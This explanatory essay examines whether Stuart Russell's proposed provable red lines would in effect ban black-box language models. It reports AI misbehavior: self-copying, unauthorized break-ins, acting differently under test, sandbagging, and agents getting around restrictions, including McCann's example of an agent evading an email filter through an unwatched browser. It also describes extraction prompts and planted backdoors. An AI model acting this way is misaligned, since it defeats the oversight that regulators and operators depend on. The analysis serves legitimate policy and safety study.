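# Would Provable Behavioral Red Lines Ban Black-Box Language Models?

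## What red lines, proof and black-box models mean here

Behavioral red lines are rules about what an artificial intelligence (AI) system must never do, no matter who asks or why. Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has argued since 2023 that governments should put a short list of them into law and make every developer prove, before release, that its system will obey them. Much of the AI the public uses today runs on large language models, programs such as ChatGPT that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing. Russell holds that nobody can prove that such models will obey the rules, and that this is a reason to build AI another way. His critics reply that the requirement is impossible to meet, or that it is a covert way to stop AI development.

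### Rules for systems and rules for people

A use restriction limits what people may do with AI, and the state enforces it, usually by punishing violators afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, for example, restricts AI-based video surveillance. A behavioral red line limits what the machine itself may do. *AI red lines*, a 2025 World Economic Forum article by Russell and eight other members of the Forum's council on the future of AI, gives the example that an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its user's behalf, must not spy on people through webcams, even when spying would help it carry out a legitimate request.

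Suppose a user asks an agent to find a good moment to phone a colleague, and the agent switches on the colleague's camera to see whether she is at her desk. A use restriction would not apply, because the user asked for nothing improper. The fault lies in how the system carried out the request, and only the developer could have prevented it. Russell and his co-authors therefore treat behavioral red lines like other limits on technology. They would have regulators set design requirements before release and impose penalties after a breach, in a mix that depends on how severe the harm is and how feasible it is to prevent.

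### Which behaviors, and what makes a good red line

Four behaviors recur in proposed red lines: a system copying itself, breaking into other computers, advising on biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and defaming real people. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, proposed all of these except weapons advice to a United States Senate forum, and added the disclosure of classified information. He described weapons advice separately as a risk, citing a study with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that showed how easily a language model gives detailed advice on making new pathogens despite its safeguards. By 2025 he and his co-authors had included it among nine candidates. The other additions were physical attacks on humans, impersonating a human, unauthorized surveillance, disclosing private information and discrimination.

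The nine are candidates only, and the authors stress that they do not advocate writing all of them into law. They ask three things of a red line:

- clarity, meaning that the forbidden behavior is well defined and measurable;
- obvious unacceptability, meaning that a breach is a severe harm which plainly offends against social norms;
- universality, meaning that the rule holds across contexts, places and times.

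By their own account, several candidates fall short. What counts as effective advice on weapons depends on the intent and background knowledge of the person asking. Defamation law has gray areas, and both it and the categories that discrimination law protects differ between jurisdictions. Russell gave defamation as an example of "obviously unacceptable" behavior in 2023, so the doubt about it is a real shift. Copying and break-ins are better candidates, though they also need careful definition. A security firm that tests a client's network with permission does much the same things as an intruder, so the definition has to rely on the word "unauthorized" to distinguish them.

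Provable red lines need to be clearer than most laws, because nobody can prove that a system has a property until someone has defined that property exactly. Of the four most familiar red lines, weapons advice and defamation are the two that are hard to define exactly.

The paper adds one more condition, which bears directly on the charge that the rule is unrealistic. For a red line to raise engineering standards, compliance must be hard by design, going "well beyond simple output filters", which are programs that scan a model's answers and block the bad ones.

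### How much "proof" asks for

Russell used the word "proofs" in 2023. In the strictest sense, that means formal verification, which demonstrates mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property on every input it may receive. Engineers have formally verified some conventional software. The 2025 article calls formal proof the "gold standard" for software but says other approaches are possible. One is the safety case, which the article defines, following the UK Ministry of Defence, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A safety case may include proofs, but it may also rest on test results, failure rates and backup devices. By the end, the article instead demands "high-confidence guarantees" of the kind that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear energy.

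A developer could therefore meet the looser standard and fail the stricter one. Both standards require what can neutrally be called demonstrable compliance, which is evidence given to a regulator before release that the system will not cross the line. Much of the disagreement over whether the rule is realistic is about which kind of evidence would be enough.

### Why a language model is a black box

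A language model is a neural network, in effect a vast circuit with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the developer gives the model a passage of text, and it assigns a probability to each possible next word. A training program compares those probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the parameters very slightly to make that word more likely. It repeats this across a large part of everything people have written, making quintillions of small adjustments or more by Russell's estimate. Developers then train the model further on examples and ratings of good answers, which teaches it to refuse certain requests. No one writes a line of code that forbids explaining how to make nerve gas. The refusal is stored in the same parameters as the knowledge of chemistry, and Russell noted in 2023 that people could very easily remove such refusals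 from openly published models.

Developers can print all of a model's parameters and follow every multiplication that turns a question into an answer, but they can't explain what the numbers mean. A programmer can prove that a ten-line sorting routine works on every list because she knows what each line is for. Without that knowledge, she would have to try every input. A language model has too many inputs for that. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 pieces, so developers test a sample and infer the rest. Russell calls the models black boxes in this sense. Anyone with the parameters can look inside, but he wrote in 2023 that what is there is "largely impossible to understand". In 2025, The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a record of a closed meeting of 76 experts in London, still listed the black-box problem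 among the obstacles to enforcing red lines. Participants worried that a system might behave one way under test and pursue other goals in the background.

### From the Senate to the Global Call

In a December 2023 Senate statement that drew on his testimony from that July, Russell argued that developers should have to show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Since "safe" is too vague to enforce, he proposed starting with proofs that a system would avoid a few plainly unacceptable behaviors. A system that crossed one of these red lines would come off the market at once, and its provider might be fined. For openly published models the recall would have to reach every copy, so each copy would need to register itself and carry code that let a regulator shut it down. Russell called the rules necessary but not sufficient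 for safety, and said an important side effect would be to push developers into research on making AI predictable.

Others soon took up the idea. At a 2024 meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, senior scientists from China and the West called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests). On 22 September 2025, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded. Their launch statement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organizations. The organizers wanted governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them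 in operation, with robust enforcement.

The Global Call differs from Russell's proposal. It names no particular red lines, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* pointed out at the time, and it asks that red lines be "clear and verifiable" without mentioning proof. Researchers who build language models could sign it without conceding that their products fail to meet its terms, and some did, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

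The Global Call's categories are also looser. In the questions and answers published with its *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, the organizers give examples of both uses and behaviors, but they list human impersonation as a use, while the 2025 article treats it as a behavior. Under behaviors they list a prohibition on developing systems *capable* of replicating themselves without authorization. This is stricter than Russell's rule, because a system that can copy itself but never will satisfies a behavioral red line and still violates a ban on the capability.

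The organizers also said success by the end of 2026 might be either a UN General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines and inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement by willing states launching treaty talks. Both fall well short of the working, enforced agreement in the call itself. Neither appears to have happened by early December 2026, although a resolution before the new year remains possible.

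The year's many diplomatic efforts produced few binding commitments. The organizers had hoped that states would endorse first red lines at India's AI summit in February. Instead, 88 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that won consensus only after negotiators made it voluntary, according to Capital's *Inteligența artificială, reglementată mai strict* (2026). At the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, Secretary-General António Guterres named red lines as one of four priorities, the policy institute IISD reported. However, the abstract of the co-chairs' summary, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, does not include red lines among its four areas of emerging agreement.

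In September, 22 political leaders called for mandatory testing before release and possibly a new UN institution to set standards. They pointed out that AI systems had recently gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, which is one of the behaviors Russell wanted to forbid. Their statement is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States and China did not sign it (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). Transformer predicted in 2025 that American opposition would keep the Global Call from changing much, which has been true so far.

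Guterres is now working to a later date. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next UN Dialogue is in May 2027. The closest thing to a behavioral rule with a 2026 deadline is a commitment by six companies that had signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to announce, by 31 December, a process for internal controls that keep models from accessing digital systems "in unexpected ways". The checks are an internal team, an outside auditor that the companies hire, and a committee of each company's board, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of these is a regulator with the power to hold back a release.

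### Four things "ban" can mean

People mean different things when they call provable red lines a ban on language models. One example of such a red line is that an AI system must never copy itself to another computer without authorization.

An *architecture ban* prohibits a type of technology regardless of how any particular system behaves. For example, a statute might forbid anyone to release a neural network trained to predict text. Neither Russell's statement nor the 2025 article contains such a ban. The experts in London came closer when they discussed an outright ban on "online learning", a technique in which a system updates its own parameters as it runs. That ban would apply even to a system shown to behave well.

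A *de facto ban* is a rule that doesn't name a technology but that no existing version of the technology can satisfy. For example, the rule on copying applies to both chess programs and language models. The developer of a simple chess program with no network connection could quickly prove compliance. If no developer of a language model can prove compliance, the rule keeps language models off the market just as a ban that named them would. This depends on the state of the art, so the same rule could be a de facto ban in one year and an ordinary product standard in another.

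A *provisional exclusion* keeps a product out until its maker brings adequate evidence. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for itself. Its safety framework, as quoted by the Global Call's organizers, commits the company to halt further development of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified sufficient safeguards. A provisional exclusion amounts to a delay if better science can supply the missing evidence, but it becomes a de facto ban if nobody can ever supply the required proof for a black-box network.

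A *stand-alone ban* bars a model on its own but allows it inside a larger system with safeguards. A language model produces text, so copying itself also requires a network connection, passwords and a destination. Its operator can run it behind a small, conventional program that blocks every outgoing transfer of the model's files. A regulator who judges the whole system might accept evidence about that program without needing to understand the neural network. The 2025 article allows for this, since a safety case concerns a given application in a given environment, and it recommends built-in safeguards as a second barrier. The approach would not help a company that publishes its model's parameters, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the barrier. It also suits some red lines better than others. A barrier can stop files from leaving a computer whatever they contain, but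 it can't block defamation that way, because the harm is in the text the user asked for.

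## The case that language models cannot comply and should get no exemption

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a Senate subcommittee that a provider should have to show that its product is safe enough to sell. "If that's not possible, so be it," he wrote. He pointed out that governments already apply this principle even to sandwich makers, and said food safety experts had assured him that far more rules cover sandwiches than AI.

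His refusal to make an exception for language models follows from that principle. He worked it out most fully in *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, a short paper that he wrote after the Bletchley Park AI summit of November 2023 and that a sceptical blogger has reprinted, with running objections, as *Red Lines*. Put together from the paper, the testimony and two later talks, the argument runs:

1. A developer who wants to release an AI system must first show that it will not cross the red lines.
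2. The showing must cover every input the system could receive, including inputs nobody has tried.
3. Nobody can try every input, so the developer has to understand how the system produces its behavior.
4. Nobody has that understanding of large language models.
5. The difficulty of making the showing excuses nobody, just as it excuses nobody in nuclear power or medicine.
6. Therefore nobody may release a language model until its developer can make the showing.

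Russell usually stops just short of saying that red lines would ban language models. In the paper he says that they are at present "not capable of demonstrable compliance" and that difficulty is no valid excuse. He was blunter in 2023 about products already on sale, telling the senators that systems that defame real people "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". He had just described how ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment finding against an American law professor and a bribery conviction for an Australian mayor. Read literally, that rule would have removed ChatGPT from the market in 2023, even without a requirement to prove compliance.

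### The burden of proof

If regulators bore the burden of proof, a model would stay on sale until someone outside the company found and demonstrated a fault. Russell wants developers to bear it, partly because a developer who has to make a case also has to reveal what the case is based on.

He takes his main example from nuclear power. The regulations define physical states such as core uncovery, in which cooling water no longer covers the reactor's fuel. An operator has to prove by fault tree analysis that the expected time until such a state exceeds a set minimum. Engineers list the failures that could combine to cause the accident, estimate how likely each one is, and calculate the likelihood of the combination. If each of two cooling tubes has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in a given year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is one in a million.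 But if one factory made both tubes from the same bad steel, the chance may be closer to one in a thousand. A regulator who can read the calculation can check whether the failures are independent, for example by asking who made the tubes.

Drug approval works similarly. A company reports its trial results with a margin of error and assumes that the trial patients resemble the patients who will take the drug. The regulator may object that a trial in adults provides little evidence about children. In both industries, what Russell calls a proof is a strong claim with explicit assumptions, and it falls well short of certainty.

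### Inputs that nobody has tried

For AI, Russell asks for something that sounds stricter. He writes in the paper that a red line should be clear enough for engineers to prove that a system will not cross it "regardless of its input sequence". In January 2026, at a question session of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he leads, he explained that earthquakes strike at random but malicious users look for weak points, according to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). An earthquake would hit a reactor's weakest pipe only by chance, whereas people search for the one prompt in a million that gets past a model's training and can post it online when they find it.

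One such prompt asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "poem" many times, and it produced large amounts of its training data, which its developer had trained it not to do. Russell's own group studied Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human and found that an average player could beat them with an odd but legal style of play that a human opponent would easily counter. Matches against strong, conventional players would hardly have exposed this weakness. In 2022, cryptographers showed that a company training a network for a customer can hide an undetectable backdoor in it, so that a specially made input produces whatever output the company wants. This shows that good behavior under test proves little, but because the result assumes a dishonest trainer, it is not evidence about whether ordinary models have hidden behaviors.

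These examples are about three years old or more, and the models have changed a great deal since, but the problem persists. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) lists OpenAI agents that got around their restrictions and a clandestine network for coordination among the events behind the September 2026 debate on slowing AI down. Russell grants that red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behavior, can give some confidence that such behavior is hard to provoke. He thinks this confidence is misplaced, because further training can reverse a model's safety training and methods for defeating it spread quickly.

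Russell then argues from untried inputs to the need for understanding, and this step is less secure. Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands on the strength of trials, which Russell counts as proof. A developer might argue that testing a few million varied prompts should likewise be good enough for a language model. Russell's best answer is again that attackers choose their inputs. A trial on 10,000 patients supports a prediction about the next million because nobody selects those patients to defeat the drug, but users do select prompts to defeat a model.

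The case for requiring an understanding of the system is strongest where someone wants it to cross a red line, as with weapons advice. It is weaker for defamation, because many false statements about real people come from innocent questions, and a regulator could learn a good deal from a measured error rate.

### Goals that nobody can inspect

With copying and break-ins, the system itself might defeat the test. Russell argues that training teaches a language model to imitate what people write, and that people write to achieve goals such as persuading a reader, winning office or talking someone into marriage. He thinks it reasonable to expect a model to acquire similar goal-seeking modes, and that something in a conversation can switch one on.

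His example is Sydney, a pre-release version of GPT-4 that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine. In a conversation with New York Times journalist Kevin Roose, published in February 2023, Sydney produced pages of declarations of love and urged him to leave his wife, although Roose kept trying to change the subject. Microsoft then limited conversations to five prompts.

One conversation is weak evidence of a hidden goal, since a program that merely continued text in the style of a love scene would produce much the same thing. But the argument doesn't depend on Russell's hypothesis being right, only on nobody being able to check it. In 2023 he reported that nobody could, despite hundreds of research papers and a new field, mechanistic interpretability, that tries to work out what the parts of a network do.

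### The airline that breeds birds

According to Russell (2024), companies' standard reply is that they don't know how to make high-confidence statements about the safety of their systems, so a law requiring such statements would stop them and China would take over the world. He answered with a fable in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers.

In an imagined history of aviation, investors put their money into breeding larger and larger birds after the Wright brothers' flight of 1903. Once the birds' wingspan reaches 150 or 200 feet, they can carry passengers, and the breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify them. The FAA replies that in all the tests the birds have eaten the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and that the breeders should come back when they can prove the birds are safe with very high probability. The breeders lobby Congress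 and get the regulations removed.

In the analogy, breeding represents training. Both methods keep whatever performs well and deliver a working product without a blueprint. Russell argues that the breeders' ignorance results from how they chose to build. "This is not the human race's problem," he said of the companies' difficulty. They chose a technology about which they can't make high-confidence statements, and the regulator owes them no exemption for that choice.

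The birds in Russell's fable fail their tests, so any regulator would ground them. The fable therefore doesn't settle the harder case of a bird that has carried a million passengers without losing one, although nobody can explain its record. Russell's two tellings imply different answers. In 2024 his FAA wanted a very high probability of few accidents, which a long enough record might establish. In the version he told in January 2026, the breeders can offer no guarantee because they don't know how the birds work, and by that reasoning a clean record would not help.

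The people in the fable could also go back to aeroplanes, but AI has no such alternative ready. In the same talk, Russell described well-founded AI, built from components that people understand, as a promising direction. He also said that the approach his own group has worked on most, machines that act for people while uncertain what people want, was still some distance from replacing ChatGPT. Barring language models would mean going without a comparable replacement for a while, and Russell accepts that.

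Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook with Russell, would apply the aeroplane analogy differently. According to Russell, Norvig thinks researchers have already found the basic template of general-purpose AI, as the Wrights did for the aeroplane, so it would make sense to keep improving the current technology. Russell disagrees and suspects that language models may be a detour. The disagreement he reports is about where the technology leads, so it doesn't show what Norvig thinks of red lines.

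### Not yet, or not ever

Russell has become more pessimistic about language models since 2023. In the testimony he called them probably one piece of the puzzle of general-purpose AI, though he saw no obvious fix for the problems caused by training them to imitate people. The paper called them incapable of demonstrable compliance "at present". In the 2024 talk he dropped that qualifier and said that high-confidence statements about the companies' chosen technology were impossible. By January 2026 he suggested that the method itself, "training a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters", might not be feasible, because it doesn't support the guarantees people require.

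Russell does not claim that no trained network could ever comply, and he gives no argument that would show it. The legal proposal has always been conditional. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading makers of language models, called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Several of his rivals endorsed the essay. Russell thought that speed was the wrong thing to discuss. He compared the proposal to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60, and asked for "a barrier across the track", which a developer may cross only by demonstrating that its system has the necessary safety properties (interview in NDTV, *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*). He added that Amodei's essay, read properly, asks for the same thing. In The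 Guardian, as InternetUA reported, he wrote that a new aircraft enters service only once it has passed its tests and been certified, and that if this takes more than a year, so be it.

The law he wants is therefore a provisional exclusion, and he plainly expects it to work as a de facto ban for as long as companies keep training giant black boxes.

Russell's 2023 remarks to the senators contain one hint of a stronger position. He said nobody yet knew enough to require AI developers to follow an approved design, as nuclear regulators can with standard reactors, but he expected people to eventually develop provably safe forms of AI, "which can then be mandated". This could mean mandating a particular design, which would amount to an architecture ban, or requiring every system to be provably safe, which would extend the logic of red lines from a few behaviors to all of them.

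On a World Economic Forum podcast, after the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, Russell mentioned new Chinese regulations that required AI systems to output true information. He said some people interpreted them as a ban on language models. He did not call them a ban himself, but he agreed that language models have no way of meeting that requirement. Chinese companies have released many language models since, so whatever the regulations required, they did not keep the technology off the market.

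### How strict a proof

Russell's standard of evidence has also varied. In July 2023 he wanted AI systems to satisfy a few basic requirements before deployment but did not say how anyone would show this. That December he used the word "proofs" when he wrote to the Senate forum. At an Oxford colloquium he asked for "some kind of mathematical safety guarantee", in the words of the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*. In the 2024 talk he said that AI would need formal mathematical guarantees, and that designers who did their job right wouldn't have to do any testing. Later in the talk he described red lines as a way of telling industry that "we want high confidence statements".

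Most of the tension goes away if one separates his long-term goal from the law he wants now. The long-term goal is AI that is mathematically guaranteed to stay beneficial however capable it becomes. For the law, his examples are nuclear reactors, aircraft and medicines, where proof means a high-confidence claim that an official can question. By January 2026 he was also saying that the tolerable level of risk should vary with the harm.

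One part of Russell's plan does need formal proof. He doubts that anyone can police software once it spreads freely, so he wants computers to refuse to run programs that don't come with evidence of their safety. He has in mind a technique from the 1990s called proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a mathematical proof about its own behavior and the receiving machine checks the proof, which is far easier than finding it. The evidence has to be a formal proof because a chip can't weigh up the test results and expert judgments in a safety case.

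In 2023 Russell was willing to start with something simpler, a cryptographic signature from an authorized producer, which a developer with a good safety case could presumably obtain. More recently he told the Estonian public broadcaster that within a year openly published models might be so capable that releasing them would be comparable to handing weapons to billions of people. He said the only solution was a lock that manufacturers build into the chips (ERR's *TI pioneer*). If those locks check proofs, as in his earlier proposals, openly published models would again have to meet the strict standard.

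He thinks language models fail the looser standard too. He writes in the paper that training on human feedback makes unacceptable answers rarer, but that such methods "support no high-confidence statements". In 2023 he said that if language models were nuclear reactors, they would leak radioactivity continuously and explode frequently. He would still disagree with the companies if everyone gave up on mathematical proof, because he thinks they can't supply the kind of evidence that an aircraft maker supplies.

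The 2025 World Economic Forum article is gentler than Russell's own paper. Russell cites "ample evidence" that making AI safe after building it does not work, while the article's nine authors say that the approach "may be insufficient". He puts the onus on developers, while they describe accountability shared by developers, deployers and end users. They accept a safety case, and they list the technological feasibility of compliance as a concern without saying whether language models would pass or fail. The difference probably comes more from joint authorship than from a change of mind, because in January 2026 Russell's association had proof of compliance before deployment among its policy priorities.

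### Why a filter should not be enough

A company might try to satisfy a red line by filtering its model's output without changing the model. Russell expects the most useful red lines to be ones that a filter can't easily satisfy, because he hopes red lines will have the side effect of improving safety engineering. A developer learns nothing from a filter about why the model produced the forbidden text.

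The rule is therefore meant both to prevent certain harms and to make companies build AI they understand. If a filter reliably stopped a system from breaking into other computers, the public would be as safe from break-ins as with a system that never tried, but companies could still build AI they don't understand.

Russell's demand for clarity also weakens his case here. He wants lines so sharp that an algorithm can detect violations, and a developer can often use such an algorithm to block them. He recognizes that an algorithm needs an exact definition, which may cover only some of the behavior a reasonable person would condemn. For example, a filter that detects a system sending its own files to another server would miss the system persuading an employee to copy them. If the law uses the reasonable person's definition, the developer still has to prevent that.

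Russell forbids *attempts* at copying and break-ins, whether or not they succeed, because an attempt indicates unacceptable intent. He notes that access controls and encryption could make actual copying much harder. But a company whose barriers kept its language model's files from ever leaving would still be in breach if the model tried to send them. The copying rule that nine authors wrote in 2025 instead forbids AI systems from creating copies of themselves, so a system whose attempts always fail would not break it.

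For a company that sells access to a language model, whether a red line forbids attempting an act or only carrying it out may matter more than whether it requires formal proof or high confidence. The company's engineers can prove things about a barrier, but to show that a neural network will never attempt the act, they need to know what goes on inside the network.

Russell counts the pressure to redesign AI as a benefit because he believes safety requirements have helped industries grow. Early domestic electricity caused frequent fires and electrocutions, so insurers jointly set up Underwriters Laboratories to certify products. He argued in January 2026 that electricity would have had a much harder time spreading without it. His other example is Boeing, which he says bypassed airworthiness certification to hurry the 737 Max 8 to market. Two crashes killed 346 people, the total cost was about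 $80 billion, and the United States lost its lead in commercial aviation for years.

Boeing's experience shows that skipping a known test can cost far more than taking it, but not that an industry can pass a test for which nobody has a method. Boeing knew how to certify an aircraft and, on Russell's account, chose not to do it properly, whereas developers of language models would first have to invent a method.

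## The reply that the requirement is unrealistic

Some critics doubt that anyone could invent such a method for language models or anything else as capable. The most direct reply to Russell is the commentary in *Red Lines*, where the blogger calls the idea of a developer's proof "nonsense". The blogger expects a regulator to be unable to follow the proof after a dozen pages, and doubts that an algorithm could find every dangerous situation for the regulator.

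People have raised more careful objections to related proposals, such as a 2015 research agenda that Russell wrote with colleagues and later plans to control advanced AI by mathematical proof. Russell can accept an objection that shows only that language models can't comply, because he says so himself. But if no system of similar ability could comply, the companies had no better technology to choose, and the rule would ban general-purpose AI, however anyone built it.

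### No program can check every program

Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether any given program will ever copy itself to another computer. An engineer could wrap any program in a new one that runs the original with the network switched off, then copies itself if the original finishes. Running the checker on the new program would tell her whether the original finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs, so the checker can't exist. In 1953 Henry Rice showed that the same argument applies to every question about what programs do, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

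Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, applied Rice's theorem to AI agents, partly in answer to the word "prove" in the 2015 agenda. In his model, an agent acts, perceives what follows and acts again. A rule of conduct classifies every possible history of actions and perceptions as acceptable or unacceptable, and an agent complies if it always chooses an action that keeps its history acceptable. Jilk assumes that the rule forbids something and always leaves the agent an acceptable option. Even so, no general procedure can decide, for every agent and every such rule, whether the agent complies.

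McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, makes the same argument about agents that send emails, query databases and call other software. In his example, a filter checks an agent's outgoing emails for sensitive information, but the agent fetches sensitive data from a database, encodes it in a web address and opens the address in its browser, which nobody is watching. Overseers can block this route once they know of it. But no tool can find every such route in every agent's program, because that tool would again be a universal checker.

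None of this stops a developer from proving something about one particular program. Jilk acknowledges this and points out that an agent that never acts is easy to prove compliant. Russell doesn't ask for a universal checker. He wants the developer to supply the proof, and a machine can check a formal proof of any length. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who argues for provably safe AI, likewise tells people who cite Turing's result that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design their software so that they can verify it.

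*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argues that developers can build provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. The guarantee would then come from the architecture and would not have to be imposed on a finished model. This is close to Russell's distinction between making AI safe and making safe AI.

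Proving compliance takes a great deal of work and makes systems less general. Jilk expects developers to need a new proof after every change to the code, and a proof about a system that learns must cover everything it might ever experience. McCann notes that a developer can make compliance decidable by restricting the language in which agents write their programs, but the agents will then be able to do less. Even a restricted agent may have too many possible behaviors to check. By McCann's formula, an agent with ten tools, ten possible settings for each and ten steps in which to use them could behave in something like 10^100 ways.

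Rice's theorem has little to do with why a language model on its own fails Russell's test. A model with fixed parameters accepts prompts up to a fixed length and does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each word of its answer. Its maker could therefore try every prompt in principle, though there are too many to try in practice. The theorem matters when the model can write and run programs of any kind.

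Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, also separates unsolvable problems from those that are merely too large, and allows that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment. He is more worried about systems that rewrite themselves. He argues that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe today will still be safe after its next modification, and that Melo and colleagues' solution therefore gives no lasting guarantee. Using a second AI as an auditor doesn't help, because any AI able to audit the first would need an auditor too.

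A developer could allow only modifications that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita replies that every such measure sacrifices generality, speed of checking or exactness. But he counts a system as general only while it can keep changing its own behavior, so a machine that did every office job with fixed parameters would count as narrow. A regulator could accept this loss of generality, certify each version separately, and refuse systems that rewrite themselves freely after release. The experts in London had roughly this in mind when they discussed banning online learning.

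The broadest claim is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by Vassilev (2025), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He argues that some forbidden prompts will get through any set of guardrails. He says this holds for neural networks, for neuro-symbolic systems, which combine networks with explicit rules, and for hybrids, because all of them compute. If he is right, the kind of AI that Russell favors would fail along with language models. His proof adapts Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

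The last step of the proof is doubtful, though. The truth that no checker can establish is about the length of the shortest program that prints a given prompt, and a filter doesn't need to know that to recognize a request for a bomb recipe. Besides, a guardrail that blocked every prompt would let nothing through, though it would be useless. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that artificial general intelligence can't be fully predictable or adhere totally to safety requirements. Russell could accept even this, since red lines cover a few behaviors and leave the rest unpredicted.

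Undecidability applies to any system flexible enough to run arbitrary programs, whether or not it contains a language model. It implies that a developer who wants a proof must accept limits on the design from the start, not that compliance is impossible.

McCann proposes one such limit. An agent's program may compute anything but can never act directly. It can only submit a structured request, such as "send this file to this address", which a single gate grants or refuses. The gate checks only the request, not the program behind it, so Rice's theorem no longer applies. Jilk described a similar device, which he called a deontological governor. A developer would need to verify it only once, since it stays the same while the agent behind it learns. He thought it would be difficult to keep the agent from tampering with the governor and to ensure that any successor the agent creates has the same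 one.

A gate would work as well with a language model behind it as with any other system, so this answer to undecidability doesn't favor Russell's alternatives. In McCann's browser example, the gate would receive the request to open the web address, but it would have to either refuse all unfamiliar addresses or detect that this one contained stolen data. McCann himself warns that a gate will faithfully enforce a bad policy.

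### Proofs about a world that nobody can model

A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only if the symbols match the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of the navigation system that would guide it down. The tool checked every permitted input and established that the design had no logical errors. This did not prove that the landing would succeed, because a defective transistor could still have made it fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and faulty software accounts for only part of the risk.

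Several proposed red lines depend heavily on the world outside the computer. To prove that a system will never help anyone make a dangerous virus, a developer must be able to tell which genetic sequences are dangerous, which means predicting what a new virus would do inside a human body. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately minimal cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said that such proposals require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He was criticizing plans to verify the biological effects of AI rather than Russell's rule, but a strict version of the rule on weapons advice would need the same science.

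Rules can be hard to word even where the science is simple. Jilk takes the rule "never kill a human" and supposes that a system can already recognize humans. Any list of ways to kill will be incomplete, and a system with something to gain will find one that its designers left out. If the designers instead write "do not be the cause of a human's death", they have to define "cause".

A program can break into someone's old database server by sending a series of ordinary requests that happens to trigger an undiscovered fault. Although break-ins look purely digital, a proof that rules them out would have to describe every system the program might contact. The blogger makes a similar point against Russell with the fatal crash of an Australian military helicopter, which was flying in formation when a rain shower cut visibility. The blogger doubts that any proof-checking algorithm would have accounted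 for the rain.

Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, and they want machines such as DNA synthesizers to run only with a proof of safety. Omohundro answers doubts about modelling by saying that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday conditions, that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and design rules, and that AI will soon make proofs easy to write. The forecast about proof-writing has held up. But knowing the laws that govern particles is not enough to predict an infection, and making proofs easier to write doesn't supply the missing biological knowledge.

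Omohundro's better answer is to prove something more modest. When a sceptic asked whether he could prove that something like a human brain would always act safely, he replied that he was concerned with infrastructure, by which he meant software without security holes, encryption that mathematics can't break, and chips that enforce limits on the AI running on them. Chips with proven properties could restrict an AI's ability to copy itself without anyone having to model human society. He admits that an AI hiding outside the protected infrastructure could be a huge problem.

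This suggests that the objection is much stronger against some red lines than others. Jilk distinguishes an agent's actions from their consequences, and a rule against copying can be written almost entirely in terms of actions, such as which files leave which machine. Rules against weapons advice and defamation depend on who reads the text and on facts about real people, which no program contains in full.

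The objection also applies to other systems. Even if a system were built from perfectly understood parts, no one could prove that its chemistry lessons were harmless without a model of its reader. A language model's developer has the additional problem that she can't establish what the model will say.

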